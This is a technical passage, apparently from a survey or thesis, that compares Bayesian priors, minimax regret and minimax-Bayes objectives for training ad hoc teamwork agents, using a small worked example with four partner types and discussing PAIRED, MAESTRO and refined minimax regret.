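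A fitted model of partners is a better basis for a prior than a count of the policies somebody happened to write. But a model fitted only to simulated partners inherits the weights its designers gave to that population. A model fitted to human games describes how those players behaved in those games, and the agent may meet other partners. The adversary in Chaudhary and colleagues' method searches a model of this kind for difficult partners, so it replaces the fitted weights with its own.

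### How much the choice depends on the prior

In the one-shot example, small changes in the weights can change the best action. If L, R, N and S are equally likely, Left averages 2.5, Right 1.5 and Alone 2.25, so the agent should go Left. With weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, Left averages 2, Right 1.2 and Alone 2.4, so it should work Alone. In general, Left beats Alone when

$$10\,\beta(L) > 3\,\bigl[\beta(L)+\beta(R)+\beta(N)\bigr], \quad\text{that is,}\quad 7\,\beta(L) > 3\,\bigl[\beta(R)+\beta(N)\bigr]$$

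The weight on S does not affect the comparison, because no choice earns anything with S. L's share of the remaining weight has to be above 30%. Equal weights give L a third, which is just enough, and the second prior gives it a quarter, which is too little. Right beats both alternatives when $6\beta(R) > 10\beta(L)$ and $\beta(R) > \beta(L)+\beta(N)$.

A Bayesian can reply that mistakes near the threshold are cheap. If the second set of weights is correct and the designer used the first, the agent goes Left and averages 2 where it could have averaged 2.4. More generally, suppose that returns lie between 0 and $M$, that the true frequencies are $\beta$, and that the designer trained the agent on $\beta'$. Replacing one set of weights by the other changes any policy's average by at most half of $M$ times the total difference between them. Doing this once for the policy the designer chose and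 once for the policy that is really best gives

$$\text{loss in average return} \;\le\; M\sum_{\sigma}\bigl|\beta(\sigma)-\beta'(\sigma)\bigr|$$

Here the total difference is 0.3 and $M$ is 10, so the bound is 3, far above the actual loss of 0.4. A roughly correct prior therefore gives a policy that is nearly as good as the best, on average over the actual partners. A badly wrong prior can give a much worse policy. If N makes up 90% of partners and L and R 5% each, an agent that goes Left averages 0.5, while working Alone would earn 3.

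Average return and average regret rank policies the same way, whatever the weights on the partners are. With equal weights on the four partners, Left has an average return of 2.5 and an average regret of 2.25, while Alone has an average return of 2.25 and an average regret of 2.5. For each policy, the two numbers add up to 4.75, the average best-response value. A Bayesian designer can therefore train on returns without computing best responses.

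### Whether evidence corrects the prior

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019) tested whether the prior matters beyond the first few moves if the agent soon finds out who its partner is. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, dates from 2015 but was posted later. They ran HBA on 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. The players agree on the best outcome in 21 of the games and disagree in the other 57. In every run, HBA received a list of ten types that included the partner's true type. Some partners were randomly generated programs and played for 100 rounds. Others tried to learn HBA's behaviour and played for 10,000 rounds.

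The experiment compared ten ways of setting the prior. One gave all types equal weight, and another gave nearly all the weight to a random half of the types. Four "value priors" favoured types with whom good play leads to a good result for the agent, the partner or both. The "utility prior", for instance, made each weight proportional to the tenth power of what the agent could earn with that type over the first five rounds. For L, R and N, this would put 99.4% of the weight on L. The last four came from a linear program designed to limit the expected loss from planning for the wrong type.

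HBA often identified its partner within three to five rounds, and in most cases within twenty. Yet the prior had statistically significant effects on long-run payoffs with every class of types, partners and games. Albrecht and colleagues explain that different priors lead to different opening moves. The partner reacts to those moves, the agent reacts to the partner, and play can settle into a different pattern with different payoffs. Looking further ahead sometimes reduced the effect, because the agent could find a way to steer play back to a better pattern. In other cases it increased the effect, because the agent could see differences between the types that a short-sighted agent would miss, and so acted on its prior from the start.

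The agent consistently earned more with the utility prior than with equal weights. Priors that favoured the partner's payoff raised the partner's earnings and the joint total. The random prior made no consistent difference, so concentrating the weight on fewer types wasn't enough by itself. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that software could set the prior automatically to suit a chosen goal.

That is an odd result if a prior is meant to express what the designer believes. A randomly generated partner came from the same generator as the nine other types on the list, so equal weights were the accurate belief about it. With unlimited planning, no other prior could do better on average. The utility prior's advantage in those games probably comes from HBA's short planning horizon. An optimistic prior partly compensates for this by encouraging moves whose benefits come later. The designer is then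 using the prior as a setting to tune, so the coherence arguments no longer support the choice of weights.

Evidence does correct the prior when play is long and the agent can undo its mistakes. Suppose the one-shot example repeats for $T$ rounds with the same partner, and the agent has to go left to find out whether L is there. It could try Left once and, if nobody comes, work Alone from then on. Compared with always working Alone, this gains $7T$ with L, loses 3 with R or N, and makes no difference with S. The trial is worth making when

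$$7T\,\beta(L) > 3\,\bigl[\beta(R)+\beta(N)\bigr]$$

For one round, this is the same as the earlier condition. Under the weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, for which Alone was best, two rounds are enough to make trying Left worthwhile. Over ten rounds, trying Left is worthwhile if L makes up more than about 4% of the partners other than S, and over a hundred rounds, if it makes up more than about 0.4%. With that many rounds, designers who disagree widely about how common L is would still choose the same opening move.

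The calculation assumes that a failed attempt loses only one round's return. On Taylor-Davies and colleagues' grid, where players can't leave a reward tile, the agent gets no second attempt, and some partners respond to a single bad move for the rest of the game. The calculation also assumes that L starts with a weight above zero, because evidence can't raise a weight of zero.

In larger tasks the designer usually can't write out the types and the updating rule, so they train a network to adapt from the history of play. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods in a cooking game where each player sees only part of the kitchen. One imitates records of another algorithm learning. The other, whose design draws on Bayesian inference, predicts the best action from examples of play. Every partner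 kept the same policy throughout, which should make learning about it easier. With unfamiliar partners, both methods still often scored below simple random baselines, and they showed no clear improvement as play went on. Changing the length of the history or adding information about the partner's actions didn't solve the problem. The test was hard because the training partners were all neural networks and the test partners were all hand-written programs. But an agent that doesn't learn from its partner's behaviour keeps, throughout the game, whatever bias its training distribution gave it.

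## The case for minimax regret

A designer who trusts no prior can still compare policies by their regret, which is how much better the agent could have done with each partner. Regret with S is always zero because no policy earns anything with S. Such a partner doesn't affect the choice of policy, so the designer doesn't have to identify and exclude it in advance. Regret with L can be as high as 10, so any policy that does badly with L has high regret.

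Minimax regret also limits the influence of partners like N, with whom the agent can earn only a little. When returns are never negative, regret with a partner can't exceed the best-response value for that partner. Let $v$ be the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve. Adding any number of partners whose best-response values are at most $v$ leaves the same policies optimal. By contrast, a single such partner can determine which policy is optimal under maximin, and each one added shifts the average under equal weights.

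### Solving the example

If the agent has to pick a single action, the largest regrets are 6 for Left, 7 for Alone and 10 for Right, so it goes Left. A mix does better. Suppose the agent goes Left with probability $p$ and Right otherwise. Its regret is $10(1-p)$ with L, $6p$ with R, 3 with N and 0 with S. Raising $p$ lowers the regret with L and increases the regret with R, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

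$$10(1-p) = 6p, \qquad p = \tfrac{5}{8}$$

The agent goes Left with probability 5/8 and Right with probability 3/8, and its largest regret is 3.75.

The minimax regret policy never works Alone. With weights of 3/8 on L and 5/8 on R, the average regret is 3.75 for both Left and Right, but 4.5 for Alone. A policy that sometimes works Alone therefore averages more than 3.75 over these two partners, so its regret with at least one of them is above 3.75. Regret with N doesn't affect this result because it is never more than 3.

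When L and R are the only partners, minimax regret favours the larger job, because missing it loses more. If the job on the left is worth 10,000, the minimax-regret agent goes Left about 99.94% of the time. Maximin uses the opposite odds, because it evens out the two returns by going to the smaller job more often.

Under minimax regret, unlike maximin, learning who the partner is has value. An agent that gives up 0.1 of its payoff for that information has a regret of 0.1 with every partner, and a minimax-regret designer would give up as much as 3.75 for it.

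Another argument for minimax regret is that payments the agent can't influence don't change the policy it selects. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) define "bonus invariance" as the axiom that adding a constant to every entry in one column of the table should not change the choice. Maximin violates this axiom. If we leave S out and give the agent an extra 5 whenever its partner stays away, whatever the agent does, N is no longer the worst partner, and maximin switches from Alone to its mix of Left and Right. Minimax regret selects the same policy as before, because the bonus raises the best-response value and the actual return by the same amount.

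However, minimax regret doesn't guarantee much return. The mix averages 6.25 with L, 2.25 with R and 0 with N, so it is the wrong choice for a designer who needs at least 3 with each teammate. If L, R and N are equally common, the mix averages 2.83, which is also less than Left (3.33) or Alone (3).

Harsanyi's continuity objection applies to minimax regret too. When the left job is worth 10,000, the agent almost always goes Left even if only one partner in a billion is an L. Like maximin, minimax regret gives full influence to a rare partner, but to one with whom the agent can achieve a lot rather than a little. A designer who knows that L is that rare should either use a prior or leave L out of the set.

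### From uncertain tasks to uncertain partners

Researchers had applied Savage's rule to teams before they used it to train agents for unfamiliar partners. Wu and Jennings (2013), in *Regret-Based Multi-Agent Coordination with Uncertain Task Rewards*, considered responders who must divide up tasks after a disaster without knowing the terrain, the weather or the extent of the damage. The designer controls the whole team but doesn't know the state of each task. Their algorithm keeps a list of difficult cases, each pairing a possible probability distribution over task states with the best assignment for it. It finds the assignment with the smallest maximum regret over the list, then searches for a case in which that assignment has even more regret and adds that case to the list. It repeats these steps until the search finds no worse case.

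The same procedure solves the small example quickly. With only L on the list, the agent goes Left. Its largest regret is then 6, with R, so the procedure adds R to the list and the solution becomes the mix of 5/8 and 3/8. Regret under this mix is 3 with N and 0 with S, both below 3.75, so the procedure stops without adding either.

Exact solutions of this kind cannot be computed for most tasks where neural networks learn a policy. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used learning for both steps. In unsupervised environment design, the designer supplies a task with adjustable features, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and a second learner or program chooses the settings on which the agent practises. One common method draws settings at random, which treats them all as equally likely. Another trains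 an adversary to minimise the agent's return, which corresponds to maximin, but in a maze the adversary can do this by walling off the goal.

Their own method, PAIRED, corresponds to minimax regret and uses three learners. An adversary builds a maze. The agent, which they call the protagonist, and another learner, the antagonist, each attempt it several times. PAIRED then estimates the agent's regret as

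$$\text{antagonist's highest return} - \text{protagonist's average return}$$

The protagonist learns to reduce this number, and the adversary and antagonist learn to increase it. The adversary gains nothing from a maze with no route to the goal, because the protagonist and antagonist both fail. It gains when the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist doesn't. If faster solutions earn more, the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails gives the adversary the highest score. As the protagonist learns to solve these mazes, the adversary has to find harder ones. PAIRED agents completed a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained against the return-minimising adversary and none for those trained on random mazes.

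Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches a suitable equilibrium, the protagonist's policy is a minimax-regret policy. They treat the adversary and antagonist as a single player that gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the game is zero-sum and von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. The proof assumes that the adversary and antagonist jointly play a best response to the protagonist, which is a stronger condition than neither being able to gain by changing its own policy alone.

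The four partners show why this condition matters. Suppose the adversary chooses a partner instead of a maze and always chooses N, while the protagonist and antagonist always work Alone. No learner can gain by changing only its own choice. If the adversary switches to L, both players still earn 3, and if the antagonist goes Left, it earns nothing because the partner is N. The measured regret is zero, although the protagonist's true largest regret is 7. The adversary and antagonist could reveal this regret only by switching together to L and Left. Dennis and colleagues show that, without the joint condition, an equilibrium still guarantees that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, but this guarantee is weak if the antagonist is also bad at the task. Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that training with several learners may never reach an equilibrium.

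Another of their theorems gives a reason to prefer regret when outcomes divide clearly into success and failure. It assumes that the differences among successes, and among failures, are smaller than the gap between the worst success and the best failure, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Minimax regret then selects a policy that does so, because a policy that fails where it could have succeeded has regret at least as large as the gap, while one that succeeds wherever possible has only the smaller regrets within each class. In teamwork, the second assumption is the harder one to satisfy. An agent in a long task may have time to work out what its partner is doing and still succeed, but in the one-shot example no policy succeeds at the joint job with both L and R.

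Wang and colleagues extended the method to ad hoc teamwork by having a learner generate partners. The agent tries to minimise its largest regret over partners who reach a minimum return with their own best responses. Each generated partner trains with its best response, which acts as the antagonist. But unlike a maze, a partner can behave differently with different players, so it could produce high regret by cooperating only with the best response it trained with.

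Some partners are also difficult only in certain environments. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, give the example of a competitive game in which attacking opponents are hardest in an open arena and defensive ones are hardest among winding corridors. They illustrate the consequence with a table of an agent's regrets:

| Co-player | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
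|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Co-player C has the highest average regret of the co-players, and environment 3 has the highest of the environments. A trainer that chooses them separately therefore pairs C with environment 3, where regret is 0.4, and misses the highest regret in the table, which is 0.6 for co-player A in environment 1. Choosing separately could also miss the worst pair in a cooking game, where a partner who insists on using one doorway causes trouble only in a narrow kitchen.

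MAESTRO searches over pairs of environments and co-players. It uses frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training as co-players, and keeps a separate list of high-regret environments for each one. It trains most often with the co-player whose list contains the highest regret, but gives every co-player some minimum probability of being chosen. Freezing the copies matters because a regret estimate goes out of date when the co-player changes. In tests on a laser-tag game and a car-racing game, Samvelyan and colleagues again found that separately choosing the environment and the co-player with the highest average regret did not produce the pair with the highest regret.

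Their equilibrium theorem covers two-player zero-sum games, and they left cooperative games to future work. The training game in cooperative tasks is still zero-sum, because the agent tries to reduce the same regret that the partner generator tries to increase, so Dennis and colleagues' argument also applies to partners. In laser tag, training tends to produce capable opponents because a co-player is rewarded for playing well, but a partner rewarded for the agent's regret has no such reason to be good at the shared task.

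### Regret that no policy can remove

In the task where the agent has to take a different object from its partner, its regrets with the two fixed partners always add up to 1. The larger regret is therefore at least 1/2, and the agent can keep it at 1/2 by choosing each object with equal probability. A trainer that selects partners for high regret would keep presenting these two, although the agent has nothing left to learn from them.

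Beukman, Coward and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). In their main example, an agent enters a T-shaped maze without knowing which arm leads to the goal. The correct arm gives a reward of 1 and the wrong arm −1, so even the best policy has a regret of 1. The agent could also face ordinary mazes, where it could learn to reach the goal, but the reward there is at most 0.9, so its regret can't exceed 0.9. At equilibrium, the adversary offers each of the two T-mazes, one with the goal on the left and one with it on the right, half the time and never offers an ordinary maze. The agent satisfies minimax regret even if it can't solve any ordinary maze.

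The same thing can happen with N. Suppose N leaves a light on at home, and the agent can see it before choosing. One policy ignores the light and always uses the mix of Left and Right. Another works Alone when the light is on and uses the mix otherwise. Both have a largest regret of 3.75, so both are minimax-regret policies. But the policy that uses the light earns 3 with N instead of nothing, and the same with everyone else, so it is uniformly better in Wald's sense. A Bayesian designer who gave N any positive weight would choose it, but minimax regret alone doesn't distinguish the two. A regret-maximising trainer would not help either, because at equilibrium it presents only L and R, so the agent never sees the light.

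Beukman and colleagues propose applying the rule repeatedly. The designer first finds an ordinary minimax-regret policy and the environments that the adversary chooses at equilibrium. The agent must then keep its behaviour in every history that can occur in those environments. Its behaviour in other histories may change, and the designer minimises the largest regret over the remaining environments. The procedure repeats until the adversary has chosen every environment. In the example, the adversary chooses L and R first, so the agent has to keep its mix when it sees no light, and N and S remain. The agent can still change what it does when it sees the light, so it works Alone and its regret with N falls to zero.

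Each step keeps the largest regret over all environments at its minimum, leaves regret in the environments already chosen unchanged, and can't raise the largest regret among the rest. Beukman and colleagues also prove that in every history the final policy can reach, it acts as a Bayesian would under some belief about the environment. But without the light, the refinement changes nothing, because N looks the same as L and R. The agent can reduce its regret with N only by working Alone more often, which would raise its largest regret above 3.75.

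One test of the refinement used a game with 64 levers, one of which was correct. The correct lever gave a reward of 1 and any other gave −1, and the adversary could show the agent the answer or hide it. Hiding it multiplied the rewards by 10. An agent that guesses at random then has an expected regret of about 19.7, and no policy can guarantee less. When the agent can see the answer, its regret is at most 2. A standard regret-based method trained almost entirely with hidden answers and failed even when the answer was visible. The refined method always pulled the correct lever when the answer was visible, and did as well as the standard method when it was hidden.

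Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to have regret that no policy could remove. They note that earlier benchmarks rarely had a serious problem with stagnation, partly because a single policy can do well everywhere in many tasks. This is less likely in ad hoc teamwork, where two conventions are enough to create unavoidable regret if the agent must commit before its partner reveals which one it uses, as in the mix-up over maze coordinates. The refinement also requires knowing which histories can occur in which environments, and this is often hard to establish. The idea of repeating the rule is much older. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight properties that a criterion for statistical decisions should have. None of the common criteria has all eight, but an iterated form of minimax regret does under certain conditions.

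Wang and colleagues avoid stagnation in a simpler way. Their generator searches for partners with high regret and adds them to a collection. The agent trains to maximise its average return with partners drawn uniformly from all those generated so far. If the agent keeps failing with some convention, the generator can add more partners who use it, which gives that convention more weight. This is practical, but the resulting policy is no longer a minimax-regret policy for the collection. Like the Bayesian objective, it depends on how many partners of each kind the collection contains.

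### Dependence on the menu

Regret compares a policy with the best available alternative, so adding an alternative can change how the rule ranks the existing ones. Suppose the agent gets a new action, Visit, in which it goes to its partner's home for a job that only the two of them can do there. This pays 12 with N, who is always at home, and nothing with anyone else. The best-response value of N rises from 3 to 12, and the regrets become:

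| Agent's choice | with L | with R | with N | with S | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Right | 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Alone | 7 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Visit | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the agent has to pick a single action, adding Visit changes its choice from Left to Alone, even though the returns from Left and Alone are the same as before. A Bayesian or maximin designer might switch to a new action, but adding it would never reverse their ranking of two existing actions.

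Even more oddly, minimax regret prefers Visit to each of the other actions when only those two are available, but prefers Alone when all four are. In the pairwise comparisons, Visit's largest regret is 3 against Alone's 9, 10 against Left's 12, and 6 against Right's 12.

According to TU Delft's slides, Savage's minimax regret rule violates an axiom called "row adjunction". Under this axiom, when a new option is added, a rule may switch from its original choice to the new option but not to any other. The axiom belongs to a literature that judges decision rules by the properties they satisfy. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) is an early example. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz also used this approach and credited a discussion paper by Herman Chernoff as the source of his axioms.

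Such results depend on assumptions about the payoffs. Puppe and Schlag (2006) showed that maximin is still the only rule that satisfies Milnor's axioms if the possible payoffs in different states overlap. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, a rule that ignores those states also satisfies the axioms. They found a similar dependence for minimax regret. In teamwork, the partner largely determines which payoffs are possible, so a designer can't assume that they overlap across partners.

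A defender can reply that adding Visit changes the situation. Without Visit, the agent's best option with N was to work Alone, and going Left fell short of that by only 3. With Visit available, going Left with N falls short of the best option by 12. If a designer cares about missed opportunities, a new opportunity is relevant even when the agent doesn't take it. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) treats this kind of menu dependence as a way to detect ambiguity, meaning the lack of a definite probability for each state. Under a fixed prior there is no such dependence, because average regret and average return rank actions the same way.

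The reply explains why the rule behaves this way, but the result for pairs is no easier to accept. The problem is slightly milder if the agent randomises. It then uses Visit 50% of the time, Left 40% and Alone 10%, with a largest regret of 5.7. It does use the new action, but it no longer uses Right and now sometimes uses Alone.

In a fixed task, the menu is all the policies the agent could follow, and it doesn't change during play. But designers change it when they give a robot a new tool or calculate best-response values with a larger network than the agent will have. If they use a larger network, they measure regret against returns the agent may be unable to achieve, and this can affect which policy they select. They should therefore choose the alternative policies as carefully as they choose the partners.

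### Errors in the best-response values

In most tasks the designer has to estimate the best-response values. If all the estimates are wrong by the same amount, the policy doesn't change, because every regret shifts equally. The damage comes from errors that differ between partners. Let $e(\sigma)$ be the error for partner $\sigma$. The policy that looks best under the estimates has a true largest regret that exceeds the minimum by at most

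$$\max_{\sigma} e(\sigma) - \min_{\sigma} e(\sigma)$$

Suppose the designer thinks the best possible return with L is 8, when it is actually 10, and has the other values right. The agent then goes Left only half the time, and its true largest regret rises from 3.75 to 5. This increase of 1.25 is within the 2 that the bound allows. When the designer underestimates the best possible return with a partner, the agent gives that partner too little weight.

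In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined two common estimates used in environment design. One is the highest return the agent has ever had in an environment minus the return it currently predicts. The other averages the amounts by which outcomes exceed the agent's predictions. They collected 2,500 settings of a robot-navigation task, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. They compared each estimate with the agent's success rate $p$ and with $p(1-p)$, a measure of how much there is to learn, which is highest for settings the agent solves half the time.

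The estimate based on the highest return did not correlate with $p(1-p)$ and correlated slightly with success rate. The other estimate correlated weakly with $p(1-p)$, but varied so much that settings the agent had already mastered still received high scores and took up much of the training. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicts its returns poorly because it sees only part of its surroundings. An agent with an unfamiliar partner may have the same difficulty, since it can't see its partner's policy.

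Estimated regret can also be too low when the agent has never completed the joint job. In the small example, an agent that has always worked Alone with L has a highest return of 3. If it also predicts a return of 3, its estimated regret is zero, even though its true regret is 7.

These results are evidence against the estimates of regret more than against regret itself. When Rutherford and colleagues selected only solvable settings and ranked them by failure rate, $1-p$, training worked about as well as with their own method, which selects settings by $p(1-p)$. Failure rate is close to true regret in solvable settings. When they allowed unsolvable settings, the same score performed poorly because it prioritized the unsolvable ones. Using $1-p$ everywhere assumes that success is always possible. Minimax regret becomes maximin when every setting has the same best-response value, so an error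 about which tasks are possible brings back the problem that regret was meant to solve.

Wang and colleagues estimate the values more directly, by training a best response for each generated partner. They checked these against separately trained best responses and found some errors but no consistent bias in either direction. For the partners in their final tests, they also raised the estimated best return whenever any policy exceeded it. But if a better way to cooperate exists and no policy finds it, the estimate stays too low and the agent's regret looks smaller than it is.

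## Choosing the prior by its worst case

A designer who trusts no prior can still use the Bayesian objective, in which the agent maximises a weighted average over partners, and let an adversary choose the weights. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues studied this approach for an agent in an unknown environment and credited the idea to a 1985 textbook by the statistician James Berger. Villin and colleagues then applied it to unknown partners.

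The adversary chooses the prior and the agent chooses its policy, each without seeing the other's choice. Villin and colleagues think this suits ad hoc teamwork because the designer doesn't know which partners are out there, and the mix of partners doesn't depend on the policy the designer picks.

### Why the order of choice doesn't matter

Let $U(\pi,\beta)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ under prior $\beta$. The agent wants it to be high and the adversary wants it to be low. If the adversary could see the policy first, it would gain nothing by spreading its weight over several partners. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, and the adversary reaches that number by putting all its weight on the worst partner:

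$$\min_{\beta} U(\pi,\beta) = \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} U(\pi,\sigma)$$

An agent that maximises this quantity follows maximin. If the agent could see the prior first, it would be an ordinary Bayesian agent, and the adversary would look for the prior under which even the best policy has a low average.

With a finite partner set, both orders give the same result. If $\phi(d)$ is the probability that a randomised policy, treated as a lottery held before play, picks the non-random policy $d$, then

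$$U(\pi,\beta) = \sum_{d}\sum_{\sigma}\phi(d)\,\beta(\sigma)\,U(d,\sigma)$$

This is linear in the agent's probabilities and linear in the adversary's. If there are also finitely many actions, observations and rounds, there are finitely many non-random policies. The game is then a table with a row for each of them and a column for each partner, and von Neumann's theorem applies:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\beta} U(\pi,\beta) = \min_{\beta}\max_{\pi} U(\pi,\beta)$$

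The prior that solves the right-hand side is the worst-case prior for return. Every maximin policy is a best response to it, so a maximin designer acts like a Bayesian who holds that prior.

The same argument works for regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\sigma} R(\pi,\sigma) = \max_{\beta}\Bigl[\sum_{\sigma}\beta(\sigma)\,U^*(\sigma) - \max_{\pi}U(\pi,\beta)\Bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the average return of an agent that knows its partner, minus the best average return of an agent that knows only the prior. The worst-case prior for regret is therefore the one under which knowing the partner increases average return the most.

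This result depends on comparing the agent with someone who knows the partner. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider a weaker comparison, with someone who knows only the prior. If the agent sees the prior before choosing its policy, it can choose the best policy for that prior and have no regret. If the adversary chooses the prior after the agent has chosen its policy, it can put all the weight on one partner, so that knowing the prior amounts to knowing the partner. Under this comparison, the order matters whenever no single policy is best with every partner. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the order matters for some infinite families of priors.

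### The worst-case priors in the example

For regret, the worst-case prior puts 3/8 of the weight on L and 5/8 on R. An agent that knew its partner would average

$$\tfrac{3}{8}\times 10 + \tfrac{5}{8}\times 6 = 7.5$$

Without knowing the partner, an agent averages 3.75 by choosing either Left or Right and 3 by choosing Alone. The lowest possible average regret is therefore 3.75, which equals the largest regret of the minimax-regret mix. Knowing the partner is worth less under any other prior.

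When the objective is return, the worst-case prior puts all its weight on S, and every policy averages zero. Villin and colleagues exclude partners like S with their non-degenerative condition, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the problem by mostly using regret. Without S, the best average return under a worst-case prior is 3. Many priors give this result, including any with at most 30% of the weight on L and at most 50% on R.

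A worst-case prior is useful as a check on the policy, because it is a set of beliefs under which the policy would be best on average. The minimax-regret mix corresponds to a prior with no weight on N, so a designer who expects N half the time has a reason to doubt that mix. The prior isn't a forecast of which teammates will turn up. If the job on the left is worth 10,000, the worst-case prior for regret puts only about 0.06% of its weight on L and the rest on R, but a higher payment on the left is no evidence that L has become rarer.

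Worst-case priors needn't be uniform either. Kleine Buening and colleagues looked for one in a task where an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. When each reward was worth 90% as much as one a step earlier, the worst prior they found gave both machines the same distribution, so the agent had no initial reason to prefer either. That distribution favored very high and very low chances somewhat more than a uniform prior would. Its exact shape changed with the number of machines and the weight given to later rewards.

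### Why the worst-case prior is not enough

A designer might find the worst-case prior first and then train an agent on it in the usual way. This doesn't necessarily produce a robust policy. Villin and colleagues give two properties of a solution $(\pi^*,\beta^*)$ for return:

$$U(\pi^*,\beta) \ge U(\pi^*,\beta^*) \quad \text{for every } \beta$$

$$U(\pi^*,\beta^*) \ge U(\pi,\beta^*) \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

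Training on $\beta^*$ aims only to find a best response to $\beta^*$, which doesn't guarantee that the agent does at least as well under every other prior. When $\beta^*$ puts all its weight on S, every policy is a best response, so this training can't teach the agent anything about working with L, R or N.

The problem is easier to see with regret, because the policies no longer tie in the worst case. Always going Left and always going Right are both best responses to the prior of 3/8 and 5/8, but their largest regrets are 6 and 10. Only the minimax-regret mix keeps the largest regret at 3.75. The same problem can occur with return when S is absent. Weights of 0.3 on L, 0.5 on R and 0.2 on N form a worst-case prior under which all three actions tie, but only Alone guarantees 3.

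Every prior has at least one best response that doesn't randomise, and ordinary training may settle on it, but the robust policy often has to randomise. As Kleine Buening and colleagues explain, two or more policies often tie as best responses to the worst-case prior, and the robust policy is a particular mix of them. If the worst-case prior has only one best response, that response must be the robust policy. For instance, when the prior puts all its weight on N, the only best response is to work Alone.

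Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the difference in random environments with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps. Under six priors, they compared an approximate minimax policy, a best response to the uniform prior, and a best response to the approximate worst-case prior. They judged the minimax policy the most robust overall. The set of environments was infinite, so they had no proof that an exact solution existed.

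### Keeping rare partners rare

An adversary that can choose any prior ignores what the designer knows about the partners. Villin and colleagues mention the option of limiting the adversary to priors close to one the designer already holds. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* orders these options by how much the designer trusts such a "nominal" prior. Full trust gives the Bayesian objective, and no trust gives a worst-case objective in return or regret. The paper proposes an intermediate rule for regret, under which the designer trusts the nominal prior only about which cases are rare. The rule was designed for games against an enemy team but can also be applied to partners.

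The designer picks a threshold $\delta$. If a group of partners has a total nominal weight of at most $\delta$, the adversary must keep that group's total weight at or below $\delta$. Within this constraint, the adversary can move the weights freely. The agent minimises its largest average regret over the priors that the constraint allows.

Suppose the designer expects L 4% of the time and R, N and S 32% each, and sets $\delta$ at 5%. The adversary can give L at most 5%. The agent's best policy is now to go Right half the time and work Alone the other half. Its regret is 8.5 with L and 1.5 with both R and N, so its average regret is at most

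$$0.05\times 8.5 + 0.95\times 1.5 = 1.85$$

This partly answers Harsanyi's continuity objection. If L is one partner in a billion and the designer sets $\delta$ equally low, L has almost no influence, even when the job on the left is worth 10,000. But the agent's behavior still jumps at the threshold $\delta$. If the designer expects L 6% of the time instead of 4%, L no longer counts as rare, the adversary can give it any weight, and the agent switches from never going Left to going Left with probability 5/8. In the paper's own example, where $\delta$ is 0.12, the adversary can also raise a type's weight from a nominal 0.15 to 1.

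### The training algorithm

Villin and colleagues train the policy and the prior together. They start with a random policy and equal weights on all partners, and repeat two small updates. One changes the policy to raise its average return under the current weights. The other changes the weights against the agent. For regret, the new weights are

$$\beta_{t+1}(\sigma) = \mathcal{P}\bigl[\beta_t(\sigma) + \eta\,R(\pi_t,\sigma)\bigr]$$

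where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{P}$ moves the result to the nearest set of weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. For return, the update subtracts $\eta\,U(\pi_t,\sigma)$ instead. The policy update is the same in both versions, because raising average return also lowers average regret.

An agent that chooses Left, Right and Alone with equal probability has regrets of 5.67, 3, 2 and 0 with L, R, N and S. If all four weights start at 0.25 and $\eta$ is 0.03, the new weights are 0.34, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.17. L gains the most weight, so the agent learns to go Left more often. Its regret with R then grows, and weight starts to move towards R.

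If the policy and the prior are updated in equally large steps, they can cycle or move further and further from a solution. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore rely on a theorem from Lin, Jin and Jordan's *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019), which requires much smaller steps for the policy than for the prior. The prior can then get close to the worst case for the current policy before that policy changes much. To apply the theorem, they assume a finite set of environments, a fixed number of rounds, and a policy with separate parameters for every history. The gradient estimates must also be correct on average and have limited noise.

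Under these conditions, the algorithm reaches an approximately stationary policy, roughly one whose worst-case regret would hardly fall if its parameters changed slightly. This may not be a minimax-regret policy. An agent that works Alone with probability 0.9999 can be approximately stationary, because small changes to its parameters barely affect what it does, yet its regret with L is almost 7. Lin and colleagues note that finding the true minimum is computationally intractable in general. They guarantee only that training visits a stationary policy at some point, so the algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from the whole run instead of the last one.

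The bound on training time is also large. With noisy gradients, it grows as the inverse eighth power of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 256. Training may be much faster in practice. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) extends the analysis to less smooth problems, but still only for finding stationary points.

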